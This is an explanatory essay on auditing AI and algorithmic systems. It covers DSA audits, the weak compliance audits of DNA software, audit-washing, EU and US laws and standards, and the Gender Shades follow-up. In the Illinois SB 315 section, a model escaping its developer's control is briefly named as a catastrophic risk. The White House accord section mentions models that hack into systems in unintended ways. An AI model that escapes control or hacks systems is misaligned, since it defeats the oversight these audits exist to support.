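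ChatGPT's designation under the DSA is based on its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect OpenAI's risk assessment to cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources, since this affects elections, public health and the visibility of news publishers. OpenAI will also have to account for its advertising system and give approved researchers access to data. An auditor could ask ChatGPT the same election question many times in several languages and compare the sources it cites.

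Ordinary ChatGPT conversations often involve no web search, so it is unclear whether the audit will cover them. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI must assess under Article 34. If the Commission disagrees, an auditor could examine ChatGPT's citations of a medical website but not its replies to a distressed teenager when it doesn't search the web.

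The duty to explain may be even narrower. Article 27 applies only to platforms, while Article 38, which requires an option without profiling, also applies to search engines. An auditor might therefore have to check whether users can turn off personalised results, but have no duty under Article 27 to check whether ChatGPT accurately explains why it chose its sources.

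## Why can an audit meet its standard and still prove little?

Few of the audits described so far followed a detailed shared standard, and several relied on definitions the auditee supplied. An agreed standard should help with both problems. But judges and customers may treat compliance with a standard as a sign of a good audit, which is justified only if a poor audit would fail the standard.

Jin and colleagues read five audit reports, totaling over 280 pages, on software that forensic laboratories use on DNA samples. They concluded that all five could be interpreted as compliant with ASB 018, the US standard for testing such software. Yet the audits fell short of the standard's own aims at every stage, from the choice of what to test to the final write-up.

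### What judges take from these audits

The software gives its result as a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means that the DNA results are 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed to the crime scene sample as if an unknown person did instead. A ratio below 1 is evidence that the suspect did not contribute. The ratio can change considerably if the analyst misjudges the number of contributors.

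Before using the software in criminal cases, a laboratory must test it on samples from known contributors. The standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published a standard for these tests, ASB 018, in 2020. The main purpose of the tests is to find the kinds of sample for which the software is too unreliable to use.

Those limits matter in court. In two federal cases, judges excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range covered by the laboratory's own tests. In a third, *United States v. Anderson*, the court treated compliance with standards, including this one, as a reason to admit the evidence. A defendant may therefore be worse off if the laboratory complied with the standard without setting any limits.

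### Where the five audits fell short

The **scope** of a laboratory's evaluation was supposed to include the analyst's inputs as well as the software. Laboratories in Palm Beach County and Maryland gave the software the true number of contributors to each DNA sample when they tested how well it distinguished contributors from non-contributors. Nobody knows that number in a real case. New York's 2021 audit used analysts' estimates, which were too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples. Some of the underestimates came with false negatives, in which the software's result suggested that a contributor's DNA was not in the sample. The main tests in Palm Beach and Maryland could not have shown how often analysts' estimates cause such errors.

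New York's report claimed that a trained analyst would notice odd intermediate results and correct them, but the laboratory did not test whether analysts do this. In Colorado, the software's developer appears to have done at least part of the audit, so any analysts involved may not have worked for the laboratory.

The laboratories also rarely stated their expectations before testing. Maryland found false positive rates of up to 1.3 per cent and false negative rates of up to 16 per cent, and concluded that the software had performed "as expected". It had not published a limit, so it could have reached the same conclusion at a rate of 30 per cent. One goal of an earlier New York audit was to reliably exclude people who had not contributed, but the audit then described some false positives as expected.

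The tests were often narrow. ASB 018 treats simple two-person mixtures as suitable for testing accuracy, but all five audits used only one-person samples, which are among the easiest. To study degraded DNA, which is common at crime scenes, one laboratory degraded a single one-person sample. It did not check whether degradation made the software more likely to implicate the wrong person.

Sample sizes varied widely, and no report discussed whether they were large enough. New York's 2021 audit tested 40 five-person mixtures for false positives and false negatives, while Maryland tested 17. Even if the software had made no errors on 17 mixtures, its true error rate could have been as high as 16 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With 40 mixtures the figure would be 7 per cent.

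No laboratory called any error unacceptable or used the errors to rule out a type of sample. One report stated that false positives were "not a failure" of the software, and another called some errors "non-intuitive". Some laboratories decided to report weak ratios, such as those between 0.001 and 1,000, as inconclusive, but that does not protect a defendant against a false ratio of a million. Colorado advised its analysts to "exhibit caution" in situations that had produced false negatives, but did not specify what they should do differently.

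Finally, the published reports left out much of what an outsider would need to check them. They described the mixture proportions of test samples as "varying", often without giving the range. One report plotted the ratios for people who had not contributed, and the plots showed several false positives, but the report did not list the values.

### How the wording allows weak audits

Jin and colleagues assessed compliance by breaking ASB 018 into individual requirements and interpreting ambiguous ones as leniently as possible. Under this interpretation, some requirements took very little to meet.

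| What ASB 018 requires | What is enough on a lenient reading |
|---|---|
| "Address" accuracy and precision | Some part of the report addresses each one |
| Perform "sufficient studies" of variability | Two samples that capture one source of variation |
| Evaluate inputs that users can vary | One experiment that changes an input |
| "Consider" wrong estimates of the number of contributors | Some discussion of how they affect the system |
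| Evaluate which samples suit the software's intended use | A claim in the report that the samples are suitable |

Verbs such as "consider" and "address" describe an activity without specifying a result, so it is hard to prove that a laboratory failed to do it. Undefined nouns cause a similar problem. The standard uses "predetermined specifications" and "limitations" in its definitions but does not require the laboratory to write down either. A separate factsheet explains that limitations are boundaries on the software's use, but an assessor checks compliance against the standard, not the factsheet.

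Another weakness comes from splitting related subjects into separate requirements. One requirement covers accuracy and another covers user inputs. A laboratory can meet the first by testing the software with correct inputs, and the second by changing an input to see whether the ratio rises or falls. It can meet both without measuring how often the software is wrong when analysts supply the inputs. The hypothetical lender could likewise test its model in one exercise and count how often loan officers overrule it in another, without checking the final decisions.

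ASB 018 also doesn't require a laboratory to state which cases it intends to analyse, even though its test samples must represent them. None of the reports listed these cases, so nobody could compare the test samples with the intended use. Local Law 144 has a similar gap, because employers decide whether their tools are covered without having to publish how they use them.

The study has limits. An accreditation body might read the requirements more strictly than the researchers did and fail some of the five audits. They also had to infer many of the standard's aims because its writers did not state them clearly. All five audits covered the same product, STRmix, and came from four laboratories. Similar wording in the reports suggests that the laboratories used a template from STRmix's developer. The developer counts 91 US laboratories as users, so these reports may be a small and untypical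 sample.

Only Maryland's report claims to comply with the standard. Three of the reports are also older than ASB 018, so those laboratories can't be blamed for not following it. Their audits are still evidence about the standard, because a standard that older audits already satisfy does not require those laboratories to improve. The study shows that a judge can't infer much about STRmix's reliability from compliance alone, though it does not show that the software is unreliable.

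### Rewriting one requirement

Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify who must do what, the minimum work and the steps that lead up to it. The requirement to "consider" wrong estimates of the number of contributors could become:

> Before testing, the laboratory shall publish the largest number of contributors it intends to analyse and the highest error rate it will accept. The test mixtures shall cover every number of contributors up to that maximum. The laboratory's own analysts shall estimate the number in each mixture without knowing the answer, and the laboratory shall run the software with their estimates. It may use the software in casework for a given number of contributors only if the tests show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate for that number is below the published limit.

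An assessor could determine whether a laboratory met this criterion. For each number of contributors, a published limit of 5 per cent would require 59 mixtures with no errors or 93 with one error. Laboratories would therefore have a reason to test more samples, whereas under the present wording a larger test mainly gives them more errors to explain.

The criterion would still need a definition of "error", such as a ratio above 1 for someone who did not contribute. It would also let the laboratory set the limit, even at 30 per cent. But a defence lawyer could then read that figure and ask the laboratory to justify it in court.

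### Audit-washing

Audit-washing is the use of a weak audit to make an inadequate system look sound. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* compares it to greenwashing, in which a company gains a reputation for sustainability through trivial steps. The paper warns that an inadequate audit can be worse than a meaningless one if it excuses the harm it was supposed to reduce.

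When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to have outsiders assess its privacy programme. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, even though courts had ruled against it several times during the period covered, including in cases that suggested it had broken federal wiretapping laws. This was possible because, as the German Marshall Fund explains, such an assessment compares a company with its own goals rather than with an outside standard. The DSA auditors who accepted platforms' own definitions took a similar risk.

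Audits of working conditions have a longer and much worse record of false assurance. In September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 workers, many of them trapped behind barred windows and locked exits. Weeks earlier, the Italian certification company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a standard for decent working conditions, relying on a local contractor for the inspection. A Pakistani court later found that the fire was arson, but that does not explain why workers could not get out. Vague drafting alone does not explain why the factory passed, since SA8000 covers health and safety. A more precise standard would not have helped if the inspector had missed or ignored a locked door.

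Audit-washing can be unintentional. A laboratory may believe that its tests are thorough because they meet a national standard, but the effect on the defendant is the same as if the audit-washing were deliberate.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Companies can seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures a company uses to manage its AI. The hypothetical lender would have to define responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI, audit its own procedures and correct the problems it found. A certification body would then examine records and interview staff to see whether the lender did these things.

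The certificate would not show that the lender's model predicts defaults accurately, that its letters give the true reasons for refusal or that its approval rates are similar for men and women. A certified lender could send inaccurate letters to 30 per cent of refused applicants under 25. The lender should have a procedure that would eventually catch the problem, but the certifier need not have tested the letters. The certificate may also cover only part of the company, so readers can check its stated scope to see whether it includes lending.

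ISO does not issue certificates. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that do, including the competence of their auditors and the time they must spend on an audit. It should make certificates from different companies more comparable and cursory inspections less likely, but the audits still examine procedures rather than test models.

There are good reasons to audit procedures as well. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) point out in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that an attacker can tamper with training data in ways that don't show in the finished model. They compare AI with medicines and nuclear power, where inspectors oversee how a product is designed because they can't tell from the result alone whether it is safe. An auditor who examined how the lender collected its data might find a fault that thousands of test applications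 would not reveal. The certificate misleads when the lender advertises it as proof that its decisions are fair.

### The European standards for the AI Act

EN 18286, the first European standard written to support the AI Act, also concerns an organisation's procedures. It covers the quality management system that providers of high-risk AI must have. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, announced the standard's publication in July. The abstract in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes it as a standard for organisations, with no special rules for lending or any other sector.

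EN 18286 has had legal force as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. If the lender follows the standard, it is presumed to comply only with its quality management duties, not with the requirements for how accurate its model must be or how well loan officers must understand the estimates. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create any presumption of compliance.

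Standards on other subjects are less advanced. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was still a draft in May, when the standards bodies sent it to their national members for comment. EN 18286 reached that stage in October 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), and gained legal force a year later. At that pace, the risk standard would be ready around May 2027, seven months before the rules for high-risk uses such as credit begin to apply. Providers would then have little time to adapt to the standard, and auditors would have even less time to find weaknesses in its wording.

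The people who draft these standards decide how much freedom a provider will have, so it matters who they are. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the European Commission to be more transparent about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Jin and colleagues give a practical reason to involve outsiders. Laboratories want flexible rules that fit their existing work, whereas defence lawyers want enough documentation to challenge a result. A committee without anyone who needs to challenge results is less likely to notice that a laboratory can comply without publishing its errors.

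### Tools for some stages and not others

Jin and colleagues took their five stages from the review of 435 audit tools mentioned earlier, which also drew on interviews with 35 practitioners. According to *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, the review's main finding was that most tools help auditors evaluate a system, while few help them discover harms, communicate results or campaign for change.

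Auditors could choose from 194 tools for setting and managing standards, such as checklists and statements of principle, and 126 for measuring performance. They had 14 for advocacy and only two for communicating results, both of which display datasets. The researchers found no public registry of AI audit reports. Forensic laboratories have a voluntary registry, but it held only the five reports that Jin and colleagues read.

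A count of tools helps explain why audits are lopsided. An auditor with a free program for calculating impact ratios will probably calculate them, but no comparable program will prompt the auditor to ask refused applicants what went wrong or decide when the lender should stop using its model. The count is still a rough guide, since one good program may be more useful than 20 statements of principle, and auditors can write a clear report without special software.

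Practitioners were not satisfied with the many standards either. Some found them too vague to apply, and others complained that templates and checklists focused on fairness and neglected privacy or explainability. Several wanted regulators to translate legal duties into specific practices. One suggested separating what an organisation must, should and could do, so that people would not mistake a legal minimum for good practice.

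### The case for checklists

The first advantage of checklists is consistency. Two auditors who use the same list will at least ask the same questions, and readers can see what each one left out. Without a common list, an auditor can quietly drop a subject that would embarrass the client. Jin and colleagues could identify gaps in five reports from four laboratories partly because they had one standard to compare the reports with.

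The rewritten criterion could also cost too much for a small laboratory to meet. A laboratory that analyses samples with up to five contributors would need at least 295 test mixtures, and one that couldn't afford them might stop using the software on complex mixtures. That would protect some defendants from false evidence but could deprive others of evidence that would clear them. For a low-risk system, such as software that sorts office email, anything beyond an hour with a checklist may not be worth the cost.

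Checklists also set a minimum level of care. One practitioner in the tools study did not think they were the right answer, but added that many organisations don't know where to start. The Netherlands Court of Audit needed only its basic requirements to find that the Dutch police had not checked a forecasting algorithm for bias. Even ASB 018 requires laboratories to test some degraded or otherwise compromised DNA.

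Some also defend vague wording because precise rules can go out of date. Manheim and colleagues note that ChatGPT changed its underlying models and gained the ability to handle images within about a year, so a standard written for the first version would soon have missed much of what the product could do. If a standard contains the exact test questions, developers may also train their models on those questions. Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent board that would keep revising audit standards, as happens in accounting and aviation. Such a board could respond faster than a legislature, but auditors would have to keep up with its revisions, and industry could try to capture it.

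A standard can be precise about an auditor's duties without fixing every number or test. ASB 018 could let a laboratory choose its own error limit and the range of samples it will analyse, but require it to publish both. Jin and colleagues advise people who write standards to work out the least an auditor could do to satisfy each requirement. For "the lender has considered the effect of loan officers' decisions", a sentence in the minutes of a meeting would be enough. If the lender instead has to report how many refusals its officers overruled last year, and how many of those borrowers later defaulted, someone has to go through the files and count the cases.

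## What must follow an audit for someone to be held to account?

In the joint test of the hypothetical lender, 100 of the 1,000 refusal letters gave the wrong reasons. That finding makes the lender accountable in Bovens's sense only if it reaches a forum such as a regulator or a court, the lender answers it, and someone can order a correction or impose a penalty. Audits also seldom provide what the 100 people who received the wrong letters need.

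### From a finding to a remedy

If the lender commissioned the audit voluntarily, the report goes to its board, and a confidentiality clause may keep it there. The board can have the software corrected before next year's letters go out, but that doesn't help people who already received a wrong letter. Some of them may have spent months paying off debts when the real obstacle was their short time in the job. To put this right, the lender would have to find everyone who received a wrong letter, send them a corrected one and offer them a review.

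Finding everyone who received a wrong letter may be a large task. If the auditor checked a random sample of 100 letters out of 1,000 and found ten wrong, roughly 90 more people have wrong letters. The lender would have to recheck the other 900 letters to identify them.

US credit law offers these applicants more than the audit does. A letter that gives false reasons for a denial can breach the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and an applicant who sues successfully can recover her losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. But she may struggle to prove a loss, since an accurate letter would have told her the true reason without getting her the loan. She also has to know that the letter was wrong, and the auditor may be the only outsider who knows this. So a lender that wants its audit to help applicants should promise, before the audit starts, to notify everyone whose letter turns out to be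 wrong.

Where a law or a political agreement calls for the audit, the path from finding to consequence stops at different points.

| | EU Digital Services Act | New York's hiring law | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the findings? | The Commission; the public, with redactions | The public, as a summary | State officials and the public, with redactions | A committee of the company's board |
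| Who must respond? | The platform, which must act or give reasons | Nobody | Nobody, though the developer must publish the findings | The board committee |
| Who can impose consequences? | The Commission | The city, for a missing audit but not for a bad result | The state, through civil penalties | Nobody outside the company |
| What can an affected person obtain? | A complaint procedure; compensation through a court | Nothing under this law | Nothing under this law | Nothing |

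The Digital Services Act (DSA) goes furthest in requiring a response to an audit. A platform whose audit report is less than fully positive has one month to set out how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations. If it rejects a recommendation, it must justify the decision and describe any alternative measures. But these requirements can achieve little, as the case of X, formerly Twitter, shows.

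### How X replaced its auditor

In December 2023, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against X, partly over whether it had met its duties on risks to society. FTI Consulting still gave negative opinions on those duties in X's first audit under the Digital Services Act (DSA).

Albert reports that the negative opinions concerned Article 34(2), on the factors a risk assessment must cover, and Article 35(1), on reducing the risks. FTI could not verify that X had kept the supporting documents for its assessments, so it gave no conclusion on that duty. Keeping documents is among the easiest of these duties to audit, and the other platforms' results on it were consistently positive.

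X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on the risk duties, citing the Commission's open investigation, uncertainty about what the duties meant, and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. Those reasons would hold for as long as the investigation lasted. They were also weak reasons to reject some of the recommendations. For example, X could have assessed the harm from the borderline posts it left up, whatever the Commission later decided.

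For its second audit, published in late November 2025, X hired BDO, an accountancy firm that belongs to the European Contact Group. BDO followed the group's advice and withheld its opinion on the duties that the Commission was investigating X for possibly breaching. These included the duties on which FTI had given a negative opinion. Of the 19 services that had by then published two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors.

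Albert infers that X picked a firm it could expect to withhold its opinions. That is plausible, but companies also change auditors over fees or honest disputes about method, and X's reasons are not on record. The second audit gave no opinion on the duties where the first had found the most serious faults. If auditors withhold opinions until every appeal is over, as Albert fears they might, such duties could go without an audit opinion for years.

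On 5 December 2025, shortly after the second audit appeared, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency rules, including through its misleading blue checkmarks and inadequate register of advertisements. The fine did not result from FTI's findings, which concerned different duties. The Commission had been investigating the transparency breaches since 2023, before FTI's audit, and relied on its own legal findings. It did not decide whether X had met its risk duties. Audits can add to the facts that the Commission considers, so FTI's work may still matter to that decision.

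X had to reply to its auditor, but the reply did not lead to a ruling on whether its reasons were good enough. The Commission could decide, within a few months, whether to accept a platform's refusal. It could also require a new auditor to report on each negative finding of the previous one. Under that rule, BDO might still have disagreed with FTI about X's risk assessment, but it would have had to explain why.

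### Who chooses and pays the auditor

FTI and BDO each worked for the company they were judging. The DSA forbids fees that depend on an audit's result, and so do the Illinois and California laws of 2026. This rule stops the most direct form of pressure, but an auditor could still lose future work by giving an unfavorable opinion. If an auditor charges a platform €1 million a year and could keep the client for ten years, its opinion in the first year may affect whether it earns the other €9 million.

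Rotating auditors is supposed to reduce this pressure. The DSA bars a firm from auditing the same platform for more than ten consecutive years, and some other EU audit rules require companies to change auditors periodically. An auditor who must leave on a fixed date has less to lose from a negative opinion. X's switch had the opposite effect, because X chose the date. A fixed term would work better if the platform could not end it early without the regulator's consent. A platform with an incompetent auditor would then need a quick way to prove the incompetence.

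Auditors who face no penalty for careless work have little reason to spend money on testing, but fear of legal claims may have led DSA auditors to withhold opinions. A sensible rule would protect auditors who disclose the evidence and reach a reasonable conclusion that proves wrong, and punish those who misstate the work they did. Accounting regulators already punish such misstatements. According to Albert, the UK regulator fined BDO £6.5 million in late 2025 for faking audit evidence over several years, in a case unrelated to X.

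Publishing audit reports lets people other than the client judge the auditor. Researchers could compare FTI's report with BDO's only because the DSA makes platforms publish both. Publication also gives a company a reason to seek a gentler auditor, so it works best when the company can't freely choose its auditor.

### Three other ways to organise audits

**Public auditors** don't depend on the auditee for fees, so the Netherlands Court of Audit could tell the Dutch police, without risking its next contract, that they had failed to check an algorithm for bias. But it has examined only a few of the government's many AI systems this closely. A public body that also had to audit private lenders, employers and platforms would need many more specialists, and companies can usually pay them more. Governments might also press it to be lenient with their own systems or harsh with a platform that criticises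 them.

**A regulator could assign auditors** and pay them from a levy on the companies. The best evidence for this comes from pollution control, where *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid from a central pool and spot-checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

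The spot checks worked because a second person could measure the same chimney. A regulator could also recheck an impact ratio or rerun a lender's model on the same applications, but it could not as easily settle whether a platform had done enough to protect teenagers. The experiment also changed the assignment, the pay and the checks together, so we can't tell from it whether assignment alone would have been enough. In a field with few qualified firms, most of them may already advise the company being audited.

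**A standards board**, which Manheim and colleagues favour, would do more to fix weak tests than weak consequences. It would keep audit methods current and could give auditors grounds to resist a client that wanted a narrower test, but it would not by itself change who hires the auditors. A board could have written a rule against withholding opinions, but X could still have ignored FTI's recommendations and chosen another firm.

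### What Illinois requires

In 2026, several US measures called for outside audits of AI developers or set rules for the auditors. They mostly address dangers much larger than a false refusal letter.

Illinois became the first state to require independent third-party audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Frontier developers are companies that train the most computationally demanding general-purpose models. The bill had passed the House by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

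The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that reached similar capabilities with less computing power would be exempt. From 1 January 2028, each large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. An outside auditor must check every year whether the developer has complied with this and related duties.

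Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
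- a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

A model that unfairly rejected 100,000 women for jobs would not fit this definition. The auditor also doesn't have to check whether a model's explanations are true. SB 315 therefore doesn't cover unfair decisions or false explanations, the two subjects that matter most to someone refused a loan or a job.

Its rules on auditing are still more detailed than those of most laws. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The lead auditor must sign the report, which must describe material deviations, the methods, the type of information reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

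But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as X did. It also writes the framework the auditor uses to judge much of its conduct. The Act lists the subjects the framework must cover, so the developer can't leave out cybersecurity, but it can set its own thresholds for danger. A developer that makes modest promises may pass more easily than one that makes ambitious ones.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general. Even if those officials ask for access, the Act allows redactions, for example to protect trade secrets. An official may therefore have to decide whether to investigate a developer without seeing the passages the developer considered most sensitive. The Commission, by contrast, receives complete DSA audit reports.

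The auditor may recommend improvements, but the audit provisions don't require the developer to adopt them or explain a refusal. The state can seek civil penalties if the developer breaks the Act, including by failing to follow its own framework. Members of the public can't sue under the Act. WSGR Data Advisor notes that New York's law on frontier developers also bars such suits. California's law has no equally explicit bar, and it lets certain employees sue over retaliation for whistleblowing.

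### California and Virginia regulate the auditors

California passed two laws in September 2026 that concern auditors more than developers. The first, *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026), requires a state agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. These auditors may charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The law doesn't require any company to hire one.

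Under an earlier version of SB 813, if someone sued a certified developer over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise. Lawmakers removed that presumption. Under the enacted text, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. This is better for injured people because an audit can comply with a standard and still leave serious errors unexamined, as the audits of DNA software showed.

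The second law, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), sets up a public registry and bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" in California from 1 January 2029 without registering. The term covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that an organisation needs to comply with state law. If another Californian law required controls against discrimination or a procedure for explaining decisions, which AB 1405 itself does not, audits of them could be covered.

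Registered auditors may not check their own work, such as a control they designed for the client. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. An earlier version of the law also barred auditors from accepting a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law only stops individuals from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and immediately apply for a job with the client.

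AB 1405 requires the auditor to list gaps in the evidence and anything within the audit's scope that nobody assessed. These rules would address several faults of the DSA audits, but the report goes to the client, and this law doesn't require anyone to publish it. People can report a registered auditor's misconduct to the state, which can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Complaints against licensed accountants go through the state's accountancy board. Outsiders who never see a report will struggle to know whether there is anything to complain about.

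Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of independent AI auditors and recommend a law, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on the Illinois and California measures, expects a bill in early 2027. HB 797 itself does not require any AI system to be audited.

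### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on the safety of frontier models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
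3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company acts on them.

The accord lists risks from cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and from models that hack into systems in unintended ways. It doesn't list discrimination or false explanations.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Unlike SB 315, the fourth layer names someone who must respond to a finding. But that body is part of the company, and the public has no assurance of seeing the report, so a board that disagreed with its auditor could keep the dispute private.

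The companies later agreed that by 31 December 2026 each would hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies can hire their auditors before settling what the auditors will check. There is no deadline for finishing an audit.

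SB 315 lets a developer comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if the state decides that the federal rules are nearly as strict, equally strict or stricter. The federal rules must also require independent audits. A voluntary accord probably wouldn't qualify.

| Measure | Who must undergo an audit? | Main dates | Risks covered | Explainability or discrimination? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
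| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Audits from 2028 | Catastrophic risks | Neither |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Criteria by 2028 | Not fixed in the law | Neither by name |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody, but auditors must register | Registry by 2029 | Whatever other state laws require controls for | Only through those laws |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody | A bill possible in 2027 | Left to later legislation | Left to later legislation |
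| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Auditors hired by end of 2026 | Dangerous capabilities and unintended behaviour | Neither |

### A profession that barely exists

All these measures depend on people who can audit advanced AI, and there may not be enough of them. SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but general assurance standards contain no agreed tests for whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls effective assessment of AI an open technical and policy challenge, because it is hard to build evaluations that measure what they are supposed to.

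The California Chamber of Commerce used this argument against AB 1405. Citizen Portal reports that its representative told a legislative committee the bill was "premature" because the field lacked objective standards and a way to judge auditors. The representative said a registry without them would create distrust. The chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but its concern is reasonable. A registration number could impress customers even though the state must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement.

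Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, similarly objects that the White House accord doesn't define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with very different audits. The missing definitions are a real fault, although Desai's company sells audits and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms. Such rules could exclude experts on dangerous model behaviour, who may work at small research groups without accreditation.

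Lawmakers can't wait for the profession to mature, because firms have little reason to train auditors until someone has to hire them. New York's hiring law created demand for bias auditors, though many of the resulting audits were narrow. California's timetable is more careful than the accord's, because the state's criteria for expert auditors are due a year before registration becomes mandatory. Illinois has chosen a middle course and will require audits in 2028 whether or not good standards exist by then. The first Illinois reports should therefore be judged mainly by how clearly the auditors state what they could not test.

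Some firms are already combining the necessary skills. Desai describes a joint offering from the accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC that pairs an established examination of an organisation's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Such work could also help with auditing explanations and discrimination, since auditors would learn to run models as well as inspect paperwork. But someone trained to find hacking risks won't automatically know how to interview refused applicants or choose a fairness measure.

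### When publicity changed a product

Companies sometimes correct a product without an order from a regulator. The best-known case began with *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested commercial software that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. It used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, named the companies (IBM, Microsoft and Face++), and published error rates by gender and skin type. All three products erred most often on darker-skinned women.

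*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on new versions that all three companies had released within seven months of the first audit. It also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Same group, follow-up | Error for everyone, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
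| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

The improvements are too large to be chance, and they came soon after the criticism. The two companies that had not been named did worse on darker-skinned women than each of the three named companies. This is good evidence that a public audit can lead companies to fix a specific fault.

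The follow-up is weaker evidence of how much of the change the audit caused. Amazon and Kairos have no earlier results, so they could also have been improving, from a worse start. The researchers didn't choose the named companies at random, and those companies may already have been preparing better updates. Because the follow-up used the same photographs, the companies could have concentrated on faces like those in the test. Results on formal portraits of politicians are also little evidence of performance on blurred security camera images, and guessing gender is a different task from identifying a suspect.

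The circumstances also favoured the auditors. Anyone could buy access to the software and repeat the test, the results fitted into a small table, and the companies could respond by retraining a model. The auditors of X's risk duties had none of these advantages, and FTI criticised X publicly but did not persuade it to carry out the recommendations. Applicants refused by a lender are in an even harder position, because outsiders usually can't run the model or see other applicants' letters. Even after the successful audit, the companies corrected only later versions of their products, and the follow-up did not trace the people whom earlier versions had misclassified.
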